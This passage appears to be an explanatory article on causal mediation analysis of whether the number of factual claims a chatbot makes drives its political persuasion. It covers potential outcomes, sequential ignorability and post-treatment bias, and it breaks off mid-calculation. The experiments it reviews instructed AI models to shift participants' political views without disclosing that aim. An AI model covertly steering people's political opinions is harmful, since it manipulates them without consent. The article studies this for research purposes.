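# Causal mediation analysis of information density in AI persuasion

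## What does it mean to say that information density drives AI persuasion?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable and how much reaches the outcome by other routes. In the study of AI persuasion, the cause is a conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the outcome is what a person thinks about a political question afterwards. The intermediate variable that has drawn the most attention is information density, the number of factual claims the model makes during the conversation. Several papers since 2025 conclude that information density explains much of why AI changes minds.

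The conclusion that information density drives AI persuasion is hard to test. An experimenter can randomly assign people to chatbots, but the number of claims a chatbot makes is usually determined during the conversation. It depends on the model's instructions, its tendencies, and how long the person chooses to continue.

### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one design. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is its largest use, with three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

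A participant joins online, passes a short writing test and receives one policy at random, for instance that the UK should let police use live facial recognition in public spaces. She rates her support on a scale from 0 to 100 and explains her view in a text box. A computer then randomly assigns her to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the model is instructed to persuade her to support the policy, or to strengthen her support if she already agrees, without telling her that this is its aim. In the control group, she chats with a model about something neutral, such as cats, dogs or phones. She must stay for at least two turns and can stay for up to ten; the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards she rates her support again on the same scale.

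The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group, in percentage points. If the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 points. Because this is an average, it could mean that everybody's rating moved a little or that a few people's moved a lot. Ratings may drift when people answer the same question twice, and subtracting the control group's average removes this drift because random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. The ratings from before the conversation mainly reduce noise.

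Within the treatment group, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomised which model each participant talked to, what extra training the model had, whether it received information about the participant, and which of eight prompts (written instructions given before the conversation) it followed. The information prompt instructed the model to lead with facts and evidence. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's views before arguing. The simplest instructed it only to be as persuasive as it could. A condition is one randomly assigned version of the experiment, such as a particular model with a particular prompt.

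Later researchers have adapted the design, and "control" does not always mean the same thing in their studies. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave all 1,500 of their UK participants the same persuasive chatbot and randomised only what the screen disclosed about it. The control group saw no disclosure but still talked to the persuasive chatbot. The 12.6-point shift they report for that group is the change from before to after the chat. The study had no neutral-chat group whose change could be subtracted, so this figure is not directly comparable with the effects from the 2025 experiments.

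### Three claims behind one word

In the 2025 experiments, the conditions in which the models made more checkable claims also tended to move opinion further. From this, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that information density is "a key variable driving the persuasive power of current AI conversation".

Elsewhere, the paper calls information density a "key mechanism". The University of Oxford's news release about the paper, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, puts the finding under the heading "Information density drives persuasiveness". Words like "driver" and "mechanism" can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

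The most modest interpretation is that conditions with more claims also show more persuasion. To establish this, a researcher has to count claims, measure opinion and compare the conditions. The pattern could hold even if the claims themselves had no effect, as long as something else persuasive tended to accompany them. For example, an instruction to use facts may well also make a model write longer replies or sound more certain.

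A stronger interpretation is that adding checkable statements to a chatbot's messages changes opinion. It means that if the same chatbot talked to the same participant, in messages of the same length and tone, but made one more checkable statement, the participant's final rating would be different. This is a claim about an intervention, so supporting it requires an experiment that changes only the checkable statements, or a good argument that an existing comparison comes close to doing that.

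The most demanding interpretation is that a specific share of a prompt's effect comes from the extra claims it produces. Saying that 60% of the information prompt's advantage comes from those claims requires knowing how a claim affects opinion, how many claims the prompt adds, and what else the prompt changes. The Oxford release reports that roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion "could be traced to this factor alone", but this describes how well claim counts predict the differences between conditions. The share of a prompt's effect that runs through claims is a different quantity, and it could be half, nearly all or almost none.

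An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the information prompt produces 10 more claims per conversation than the plain prompt and moves opinion 2 points further. If each extra claim by itself moves opinion 0.2 points, the claims account for the whole gain. If each adds 0.05 points, they account for half a point, a quarter of the gain, and the rest comes from elsewhere, such as a more confident tone. If each adds nothing, the whole gain comes from tone and other factors. Each claim could even add 0.3 points, for a total of 3, while the dry style of a fact-heavy conversation takes 1 away. In all four cases, a researcher who compares the two conditions sees 10 more claims and 2 more points of opinion change. Dividing the points by the claims gives her 0.2 points per claim, which is correct only in the first case.

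Whether a correlation between information density and persuasion is enough depends on what the reader wants to do. A developer can use it to guess which of its models will persuade most, as long as future models resemble the ones in the study. A regulator considering a limit on how many factual claims a campaign chatbot may make needs to know how opinion would change if the claims were removed and everything else stayed the same, which the correlation doesn't show.

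### What surrounds the claims

A diagram of the situation has three boxes, which from left to right are the prompt, the claims and opinion. An arrow between two boxes means that one changes the other. One arrow runs from the prompt to the claims, and another runs from the claims to opinion.

The prompt is the treatment, which the experimenter assigns at random. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The claims are a possible mediator. Researchers can easily check whether the prompt affects the claims by counting them under each prompt. Whether the claims affect opinion is disputed, and calling them "the mediator" at the outset assumes that they do.

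The simple diagram leaves out length, quality and speed. The prompt also changes how long the messages are, and a longer message may persuade by looking thorough. It may change their quality, including how relevant the points are, how clearly the model puts them, and how directly it answers objections. Speed matters too, because a language model can write a long, detailed reply in seconds and a person may take that for expertise. Each of these factors has its own arrow to opinion, so part of the prompt's effect can bypass the claims. They also have arrows to and from the claims. Longer messages have more room for claims, and a model with more facts to report will write longer messages.

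The diagram also includes the participant. Someone who enjoys politics, or who is open to changing her mind, may keep the conversation going, so the model sends more messages and makes more claims. Her openness also affects how far her opinion moves. Openness is then a confounder, a variable that affects two others and so makes them move together even if neither causes the other.

A computer assigned the prompt at random, so nothing about the participant could have influenced the choice and confounded the relationship between prompt and opinion. The relationship between the number of claims and opinion can still be confounded, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned and depended partly on how the participant behaved.

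Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data show that a difference in claim counts between two groups can come entirely from the people reading. The server running their chatbot received no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. One group read beforehand that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and saw the instructions themselves. These participants talked somewhat longer than the group without a disclosure and so met more claims, an average of 8.9 per conversation against 8.0, calculated from the reported totals. Yet their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, half as far as the other group's 12.6. It is more likely that the warning made people argue back, which both lengthened the conversation (and so raised the count) and weakened its effect, than that the additional facts put them off. The comparison is therefore very limited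 evidence on whether claims persuade.

A post-treatment variable is anything measured after random assignment that the assignment may have changed, such as the number of claims, message length, the number of turns or how much the participant enjoyed the chat. Her opinion before the conversation is not a post-treatment variable, so researchers can safely compare people who started from the same opinion. But comparing people who received the same number of claims can reintroduce the differences between people that random assignment had removed.

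### How researchers count claims

Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, counted the claims because there were far too many messages for people to read. It was given each of the chatbot's messages separately and told to list all the checkable claims "in their most complete form", including any place, date or source that went with them. Each claim had to make sense to a fact-checker who had not seen the rest of the message. Statements that were very obvious or "extremely common knowledge" did not count. Information density is the total number of claims listed across all the chatbot's messages in a conversation. The participant's messages do not directly affect it. A second model rated each claim for accuracy, but false claims count as much as true ones. On a sample of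 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The procedure sounds mechanical, and mostly it is, but the instructions leave room for judgement. Take this invented message from a chatbot arguing for a tram line:

> Train fares in Britain are high. A 2023 survey of twelve European cities found that new tram lines cut car traffic by 12% and raised shop takings by 5%. Building roads only brings more cars. Trams are fairer to everyone.

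One coder finds four claims: fares are high, traffic fell by 12%, takings rose by 5%, and new roads bring more cars. Another finds only two, because she leaves out the fares as something everyone in Britain knows about and treats the survey as a single finding with two parts. Both skip the last sentence as a value judgement. Each can defend her count from the instructions, since "all" claims is a reason to split the survey and "most complete form" is a reason to keep it whole. Common knowledge also depends on the reader, and a commuter in Leeds and a student in Texas would disagree about whether the fares qualify.

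Over a conversation of eight such messages, one coder would report 32 claims and the other 16. If the count doubled in every condition, the ranking of the conditions would stay the same, and only the apparent value of each claim would halve. But the counts may not change evenly. Suppose a model with the storytelling prompt mentions a nurse who waited nine hours for a hospital bed. Coders could disagree about whether an unnamed nurse's wait is checkable, and a rule about anecdotes would change the counts for the storytelling prompt but barely change those for the information prompt. There is no common standard for settling such questions. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that the lack of a standard framework for evaluating claim extraction methods makes them hard to compare.

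### A count with the name of a rate

These studies use "information density" to mean the total number of claims. Density ordinarily means an amount divided by a volume, so the term better describes the claim rate, which is the number of claims per 100 words. A longer text can contain more claims and still have a lower claim rate.

The tram message has 40 words and, by the first coder's reckoning, four claims, or 10 per 100 words. Adding 40 words of pleasantries would leave the count at four but lower the rate to 5. Sending a second message like the original would double the count to eight and leave the rate at 10. Hackenburg and colleagues measure information density by the count, so a model can raise it either by packing more claims into each sentence or by writing more. They write of "information-dense AI messages" and of models that pack their conversations with facts, which suggests the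 former, but their measure does not distinguish between them.

### Comparing counts between studies

In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about 0.70 per message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose study appeared in August 2026, found 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, which is nearly three times as many. They also used GPT-4o to find the claims, with the same instructions and only slightly different settings, and they took their policies from the 2025 list. They suggest that the most obvious explanation is that their chatbot ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, but add that they made no controlled comparison between models and so cannot be certain.

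| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 19, from very small to the largest of early 2025 | GPT-5.6 Terra only |
| Prompts | eight strategies | information prompt only |
| AI messages per conversation | about 8 (first experiment) | 4.2 |
| Claims per message | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 8.5 |

There is good reason to doubt their explanation. The figure of 0.70 is an average over every prompt, including those that steered the model towards stories or values, and over models that include some small enough to run on a laptop. The 2026 figure comes from one recent model under the prompt that asks for facts. A fairer baseline would be a strong 2025 model under that same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues provide part of this baseline. They report that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with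 the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If its conversations ran to about eight messages, as those in the first experiment did, it made roughly three claims per message with the information prompt, which would make it denser than the 2026 model.

The size of the gap also depends on the unit. The 2026 chatbot made 2.9 times as many claims per message but about 1.5 times as many per conversation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr capped their conversations at six rounds instead of ten. Neither figure measures claims per word, so a model that writes longer messages will score higher per message even if it makes the same number of claims per 100 words.

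All this happened even though the two studies used the same extractor and instructions. Using another model to extract the claims, or a stricter rule about common knowledge, would introduce a further difference that readers couldn't distinguish from a real difference between chatbots. Counts are most reliable within a single study, where the same extractor is used for every condition. A figure such as the number of points of opinion change per claim does not transfer well between studies, because one study may count two claims where another counts one.

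## What must be true before a share of belief change can be credited to the claims?

Suppose a study counts claims the same way in every condition and finds that the information prompt produces more claims and moves opinion further than the plain prompt. To credit part of the extra movement to the claims, a researcher has to work out what would have happened if the prompt had changed but the number of claims had not. Causal mediation analysis has an exact notation for such outcomes and a formula that estimates them correctly under certain assumptions. Randomising the prompt guarantees only some of those assumptions.

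### Potential outcomes

Let T be 1 for the information prompt and 0 for the plain prompt. Let M be the number of claims in the conversation and Y the participant's final rating on the scale from 0 to 100.

A potential outcome is the value a variable would take for a particular person under a particular treatment, whether or not she receives that treatment. M(t) is the number of claims a participant would see under prompt t. If Anna would see 16 claims under the information prompt and 6 under the plain prompt, her M(1) is 16 and her M(0) is 6. Y(t, m) is the final rating a participant would give if the model followed prompt t and made exactly m claims. Anna's Y(1, 16) is her rating after an ordinary conversation under the information prompt, because that prompt would lead the model to make 16 claims to her anyway. Her Y(1, 6) is her rating if the model followed the information prompt, with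 all its effects on tone and style, but made only 6 claims.

Mediation analysis puts one potential outcome inside another. Y(1, M(0)) is the rating a participant would give if the model followed the information prompt but made only as many claims as it would have made to her under the plain prompt. For Anna, this is Y(1, 6). *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (Yin and Hong, 2019) uses the same construction for shoppers on Etsy. There, Y(1, M(0)) is whether a shopper would buy something if she saw a new recommendation panel but clicked on search results as often as she would have with the old one.

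*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) points out that the notation itself assumes the outcome depends on the value of the mediator and not on how that value came about. Six claims must affect Anna in the same way whether the model offered only six or an editor deleted ten out of 16, no matter which ten the editor deleted. Otherwise, Y(1, 6) has no single value.

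### Four effects

In the formulas below, E stands for the average over all participants.

| Effect | Formula | Meaning for prompts and claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | How much further the information prompt moves opinion than the plain prompt, by whatever route |
| Natural indirect effect, NIE(t) | E[Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))] | The model follows prompt t throughout, and only the number of claims changes, from what the plain prompt would produce to what the information prompt would produce |
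| Natural direct effect, NDE(t) | E[Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))] | The prompt changes from plain to information, but each participant still meets the number of claims she would have met under prompt t |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | The prompt changes from plain to information while every conversation contains the same chosen number of claims, such as ten |

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ a lot. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when she also takes a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug she takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. Her controlled direct effect is positive if the doctor gives her aspirin whether or not she takes the drug. A confident tone could work like this drug if it persuades only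 when facts accompany it.

A regulator who wants to hold chatbots to five claims would want to know the controlled direct effect CDE(5), which is how much the choice of prompt would still matter under that rule. But a controlled direct effect doesn't give the share that runs through the claims, and it has no indirect counterpart. Researchers can block the route through the claims by holding their number constant, but, as Pearl notes, they can't hold anything constant that would block the direct route and leave only the indirect one. They therefore use natural effects to credit a share of belief change to the claims.

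### The outcome nobody can observe

The total effect is the sum of an indirect and a direct part. To see this, subtract Y(1, M(0)) and add it back:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Averaged over participants, the brackets on the right are NIE(1) and NDE(0). Adding and subtracting Y(0, M(1)) instead splits the total effect into NIE(0) and NDE(1). Both sums hold by algebra alone. The proportion mediated is the natural indirect effect, here NIE(1), divided by the total effect.

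No group in the experiment shows the average of Y(1, M(0)), the rating a person would give under the information prompt if they met the number of claims the plain prompt would have produced. Some other missing outcomes can be estimated on average. For example, if Anna gets the information prompt, nobody sees the rating she would have given under the plain prompt, but the people who got the plain prompt show what that rating is on average. For Y(1, M(0)), the people who got the plain prompt have the wrong prompt, and the people who got the information prompt met the number of claims that prompt produces. Some of them would have met the same number under the plain prompt, but nobody can tell who they are.

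An experimenter can't create the missing case by having the model follow the information prompt and stop at Anna's M(0). She learns that this number is six only after Anna has had the conversation under the plain prompt, and Anna can't then unread it. In medicine, one treatment may wear off before the next begins, so a trial can sometimes give each person both in turn. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, that even such a trial can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

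### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues proposed an assumption, called sequential ignorability, under which the average of Y(1, M(0)) can still be calculated. One part is about the prompt and the other is about the claims. Let X be what the researcher measured before assignment, such as age, initial opinion and interest in politics. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same".

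Prompt: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Claims: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

Both must hold for every number of claims m and for every combination of prompts t and t′.

The assumption about the prompt is that, among people with the same background, the prompt a participant gets is unrelated to how many claims she would see under any given prompt and how she would respond to them. Randomising the prompt ensures this.

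The claims part means that, among people with the same background and the same prompt, the number of claims a participant sees is unrelated to how she would respond to any number of claims under either prompt, as if it had been assigned at random. Randomising the prompt does not ensure this, because the number of claims still depends on how the conversation goes. *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) states that no experiment can enforce this condition, and that researchers have to rely on expert knowledge of how the mediator comes about.

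Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment from 1997 in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the story changed the students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how important they thought public order was. They randomised the story, but not the students' existing attitudes. A conservative student might care more about public order and also have more sympathy for the Klan, whichever version she saw. Openness to changing one's mind could play the same role in a conversation with a chatbot.

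X may contain only variables from before the assignment. If the prompt changes the length of the messages, and length affects both the number of claims and opinion, the estimate of the claims part is unreliable. Adding length to X doesn't fix this, because length is a result of the prompt. Yin and Hong face the same problem at Etsy, where changing one page can alter what shoppers do on many others. A prompt can likewise alter many features of a conversation.

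### From the assumption to a formula

Under sequential ignorability, a researcher can calculate the average of Y(1, M(0)) from ordinary data. Within a group of people with the same X, the formula is:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | T = 0)

The formula takes the average rating under the information prompt at each number of claims and weights it by how common that number is under the plain prompt. It then averages the results over the groups. The argument for the formula has six steps.

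1. Sort people by the number of claims they would meet under the plain prompt. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is the sum, over all m, of E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m). This needs no assumption.
2. Look only at people who did get the plain prompt, which gives E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, T = 0]. The prompt part allows this because assignment is unrelated to the potential outcomes.
3. Drop the condition M(0) = m, leaving E[Y(1, m) | T = 0]. This uses the claims part with t′ = 1 and t = 0.
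4. Switch to people who got the information prompt, E[Y(1, m) | T = 1]. The prompt part allows this too.
5. Among them, look only at those who met m claims, E[Y(1, m) | T = 1, M(1) = m]. This uses the claims part with t′ = t = 1.
6. These people got the information prompt and met m claims, so Y(1, m) is simply the rating they gave. P(M(0) = m) is likewise the share of conversations with m claims in the plain-prompt group.

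Step 5 is the usual requirement that nothing unmeasured affects both the number of claims and opinion. Step 3 is a less familiar requirement, that how people would respond under the information prompt is unrelated to how many claims they would see under the plain prompt. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because it links two situations, and each person can be in only one of them.

World A is an invented case that illustrates the formula. In it, the information prompt raises the average number of claims from 6 to 16. Each claim adds 0.2 points to the final rating, and the prompt adds 1 more point by other routes. For simplicity, every conversation contains either 4 or 20 claims, and the average final rating would be 50 under the plain prompt with no claims. Sequential ignorability is also assumed to hold.

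| World A | 4 claims | 20 claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: share of conversations | 87.5% | 12.5% | 6 claims |
| Plain prompt: average rating | 50.8 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| Information prompt: share of conversations | 25% | 75% | 16 claims |
| Information prompt: average rating | 51.8 | 55.0 | 54.2 |

The total effect is 54.2 − 51.2 = 3 points. Y(1, M(0)) combines the ratings in the bottom row with the shares in the top row, so it equals 87.5% × 51.8 + 12.5% × 55.0 = 52.2. The natural indirect effect is 54.2 − 52.2 = 2 points, and the natural direct effect is 52.2 − 51.2 = 1 point. The proportion mediated is two thirds.

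### When the prompts do not overlap

This calculation worked because a quarter of the conversations under the information prompt contained only four claims. The formula needs a rating under the information prompt for every number of claims that occurs under the plain prompt. Imai and colleagues therefore require that, in every group of people with the same X, every number of claims has some chance of occurring under both prompts. This condition is called overlap or positivity.

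The overlap assumption fails when one prompt yields almost no claims and the other always yields many. Suppose most conversations under a storytelling prompt contain no claims, while those under the information prompt always contain at least ten. The mediation formula then gives most of its weight to the average rating after an information-prompt conversation with no claims. No such conversations exist, and recruiting more participants would not produce any. A regression still returns a number, because it extends the line it fitted between, say, 10 and 30 claims down to zero. If the first few claims matter more than the twentieth, that line gives the wrong average rating for conversations with no claims.

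In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others, which gives some reason to worry that the claim counts don't overlap across prompts. Individual conversations vary, so the counts may still overlap, but a researcher should check their full range under each prompt before trusting the result.

### The product and the difference

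Most applied researchers use two regressions instead of the full formula. The psychologists Baron and Kenny made this approach popular in 1986, and Imai and colleagues counted more than 17,000 citations of their article by 2010. One equation predicts claims from the prompt, and the other predicts opinion from the prompt and the claims:

M = i₁ + aT + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + e₂

Here a is the number of claims the prompt adds, b is the number of points per claim, c′ is what the prompt adds with the number of claims held fixed, i₁ and i₂ are starting values, and e₁ and e₂ are everything else. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives:

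Y = (i₂ + b·i₁) + (c′ + ab)T + (b·e₁ + e₂)

The total effect, c, is therefore c′ + ab. The product method multiplies a by b, and the difference method subtracts c′ from c. Both give ab, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. In World A, a is 10, b is 0.2 and c′ is 1, so c is 3. The product is 10 × 0.2 = 2, and the difference is 3 − 1 = 2.

Imai and colleagues proved that the product of coefficients, ab, equals the natural indirect effect if sequential ignorability holds and the linear equations are correct. The regressions still produce an estimate when sequential ignorability doesn't hold. Baron and Kenny also asked researchers to show first that the total effect isn't zero, which Imai and colleagues consider unnecessary because a direct effect can cancel out an indirect one. Opposing effects can also make the proportion mediated hard to interpret. If the claims add 3 points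 and a dry style subtracts 1, the total effect is 2 points and the proportion mediated is 150%.

The equations also assume that a claim is worth the same under both prompts. Suppose instead that each claim adds 0.2 points under the information prompt but only 0.1 under the plain one, perhaps because the information prompt also makes the model explain its facts better. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the equation for opinion needs another term for it:

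Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + hTM + e₂

Now NIE(t) = a(b + ht), and NDE(t) = c′ + h × E[M(t)]. With a = 10, b = 0.1, h = 0.1 and c′ = 0.4, the total effect is again 3 points, but it can be divided in two ways. The first adds NIE(1), which is 2 points, to NDE(0), which is 1, so the claims get two thirds of the credit. The second adds NIE(0), which is 1 point, to NDE(1), which is 2, so the claims get one third. The results differ because one point of the total arises only when the extra claims and the information prompt occur together, and that point is counted in the indirect effect in the first division and in the direct effect in the second. Neither division is more correct, so a researcher who reports a single proportion should state which one she used.

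If she leaves the interaction out of the regression, the product and the difference still agree. With groups of equal size and the counts from World A, both give about 1.6 points, which matches neither of the two indirect effects. If she includes the interaction, they no longer agree. The product ab is 1 point, which is NIE(0). The difference c − c′ is 2.6 points, which isn't an indirect effect, because c′ is now the controlled direct effect with no claims, 0.4 points.

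*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (Fu, 2024) describes a further problem, caused by differences between people. Suppose that for half the participants the prompt adds 15 claims worth 0.3 points each, and for the other half it adds 5 claims worth 0.1 points each. On average it adds 10 claims, and a claim is worth 0.2 points on average, so multiplying the averages gives 2 points. But the people who see more extra claims are also persuaded more by each one, so the true average indirect effect is 2.5 points. Fu writes that the difference method avoids this bias. It does if the true average total and direct effects are known, but not if both are estimated from the regressions above, because there the difference equals the product.

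### Are cross-world quantities meaningful?

In 1992, Robins and Greenland defined the "pure" direct effect as the effect of a treatment when the mediator is kept at its untreated value. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes, renamed the effect "natural". He also gave conditions under which researchers can estimate it, including cross-world independence. Statisticians have argued about those conditions ever since, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the field as roughly divided into "skeptics" and "advocates".

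Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) object in *Mediation misgivings* that Y(1, M(0)) combines two states that can never occur together, so no trial can confirm or refute an estimate that relies on it. They also argue that no policy could give each person the mediator value she would have had under a treatment she didn't receive. They think epidemiologists would often do better to estimate controlled direct effects.

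Pearl defends natural effects on the grounds that some practical questions are about them. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the manufacturer may want to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. Each patient would then take as much aspirin as they do without the drug, and this amount differs between patients, so the answer is a natural direct effect. A developer has a similar question if they want to keep the style of the information prompt but return the number of claims to its usual level.

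The sceptics' worry about testing is practical as well as philosophical. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, construct a case in which nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome in either treatment group and the formula still fails. They imagine a gene that slows walking, the mediator, only in people who don't have knee surgery, and affects quality of life, the outcome, by worsening scars only in people who do.

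World A could have a similar problem that the data would not reveal. Suppose that an eighth of the participants are curious. Under the plain prompt, the model gives them 20 claims because they keep asking questions, and gives everyone else 4. Under the information prompt, the model volunteers facts, so curiosity no longer affects the number of claims, but each claim now moves curious people by 0.55 points and the rest by 0.15, an average of 0.2. Every number in the World A table stays the same, so the formula still gives an indirect effect of 2 points. The true effect is 1.3 points, because the people who would get 20 claims under the plain prompt are the ones whom each claim persuades most under the information prompt. The proportion mediated is therefore 43% rather than two thirds.

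The example is contrived, and Andrews and Didelez admit that such cases are hard to imagine in practice. They also credit Robins and Greenland with a way to do without cross-world independence. If switching the prompt has the same direct effect on a person however many claims she encounters, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal, and the single-world assumptions are enough. This is hard to believe for chatbots, since a confident tone probably works differently with 20 facts behind it than with none.

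Researchers can also report the range of effects consistent with the data instead of a single figure. This range is often wide. In one of Andrews and Didelez's simulations, the true direct effect was −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the range consistent with the data was −0.42 to 0.57.

Another response is to ask a slightly different question. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) reviews two alternatives. Interventional effects replace each person's own M(0) with a random draw from the claim counts that occur under the plain prompt. In the world with the curious participants, the formula's 2 points are the correct interventional effect but the wrong natural effect. Nabi and Benkeser object that doctors would rarely assign a mediator at random like this. The objection is weaker for chatbots, because a program could in principle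 set a random number of claims for each conversation.

The separable effects approach splits the treatment into components. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) shows that a natural direct effect can correspond to a real experiment if one component of the treatment acts only through the mediator and the other only outside it. For the information prompt, this would mean separating the instruction to supply facts from everything that affects tone and style. Y(1, M(0)) would then be an ordinary condition in which the model follows only the instructions about style. This works only if the instruction to supply facts changes nothing except the number of claims, but a model that follows it will probably write longer messages too.

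## Why can adjusting for the number of claims mislead, even in a randomised experiment?

To estimate how much the information prompt would move opinion without its extra claims, a researcher has to compare people who were assigned to different prompts but encountered the same number of claims. Both the mediation formula and any regression that includes the number of claims rely on this comparison. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable overall, but people who encountered 11 claims in one group may still differ from those who encountered 11 in the other, because participants help determine how many claims they encounter.

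In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns or stay for ten. If they ask the chatbot for evidence, it will probably reply with facts, and if they object to a point, it may well offer more. Suppose the plain prompt usually leads to six claims and the information prompt to 16. Beth gets the plain prompt but sees 11 claims because she stays to the end and keeps asking questions. Carol gets the information prompt and also sees 11, because she types one-word replies and leaves early. A regression that adjusts for the number of claims treats Beth and Carol as comparable, even though Beth was far more engaged, and engaged people may change their minds more whatever the chatbot tells them.

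### Equal counts, different people

Post-treatment bias arises when a researcher adjusts for a variable that the treatment may have changed, or uses such a variable to decide whom to include. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with an imaginary trial of a civics class that aims to get more students to vote. The researcher measures students' interest in politics after the class, then compares students with equally low interest who did and did not take it. Students who still have little interest after the class are mostly people who would not vote whatever happened, and in the example they tend to come from the poorest families. The uninterested students who did not take the class include many whom it would have made more interested. This second group may vote more, so the class can appear to reduce turnout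 even if it does no harm. Adjusting for political interest has made the groups differ in family background, which the researcher may never have measured.

For the prompts, call the unmeasured difference between people U, and let γ be the number of points that one unit of U adds to the final rating. If the claims themselves do nothing, the formula of Montgomery and colleagues becomes:

Difference in ratings at m claims = effect of the prompt + γ × (average U at m claims under the information prompt − average U at m claims under the plain prompt)

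Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average if the analysis doesn't adjust for claims. Once it does, the bracket can take any value, so the bias can have any size and either sign, and adding participants doesn't reduce it.

Montgomery and colleagues also show the bias in a real experiment. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court, and asked how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and this sentence lowered support for her by an estimated 0.21 points. A researcher might suspect that the sentence worked by making Eid seem further from the participant's own politics, and so adjust for that perceived distance. The estimated effect then shrinks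 to 0.06 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After this adjustment, the sentence appears to raise support by 0.26 points among participants who saw themselves as close to Eid and to lower it by 0.46 points among the rest.

Neither of the last two figures measures the effect on a fixed group of people. The sentence about Trump made Eid seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it. Dividing the sample by perceived distance made the groups differ in ideology, even though participants had reported their ideology before the experiment began.

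Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. These studies adjusted for a post-treatment variable or dropped participants because of one. Losing some participants is hard to avoid. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after random assignment without giving a final rating, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses using the missing participants' initial ratings as their final ones, and the main results held. So few missing people can bias the results only to a limited extent, whereas adjusting for the number of claims affects the comparison for everyone.

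### World B

In World A, the invented case from the previous section, each claim added 0.2 points and the prompt added 1 point by other routes, so two thirds of the prompt's total effect of 3 points came through the claims. World B is a second invented case in which the claims have no effect.

Let U be a participant's engagement, on a scale where its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Each unit of engagement adds 2 claims to the conversation, because engaged people ask more and stay longer, and 1 point to the final rating. The information prompt adds 10 claims and, by routes that have nothing to do with claims, 3 points. With T equal to 1 for the information prompt and 0 for the plain prompt:

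M = 6 + 10T + 2U + e₁

Y = 51.2 + 3T + U + e₂

The number of claims, M, doesn't appear in the equation for opinion, Y. The term e₁ has a variance of 6 and stands for everything else that changes the number of claims, such as the topic, while e₂ stands for everything else that changes the opinion rating. Both terms are unrelated to engagement, the prompt and each other.

A researcher who hasn't measured engagement regresses the rating on the prompt and the number of claims. Because the prompt is in the regression, the estimated value of a claim depends only on how claims and ratings vary together among people with the same prompt. It equals their covariance divided by the variance of the claims:

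1. Among people with the same prompt, the variance of the claims is 2² × 1 + 6 = 10.
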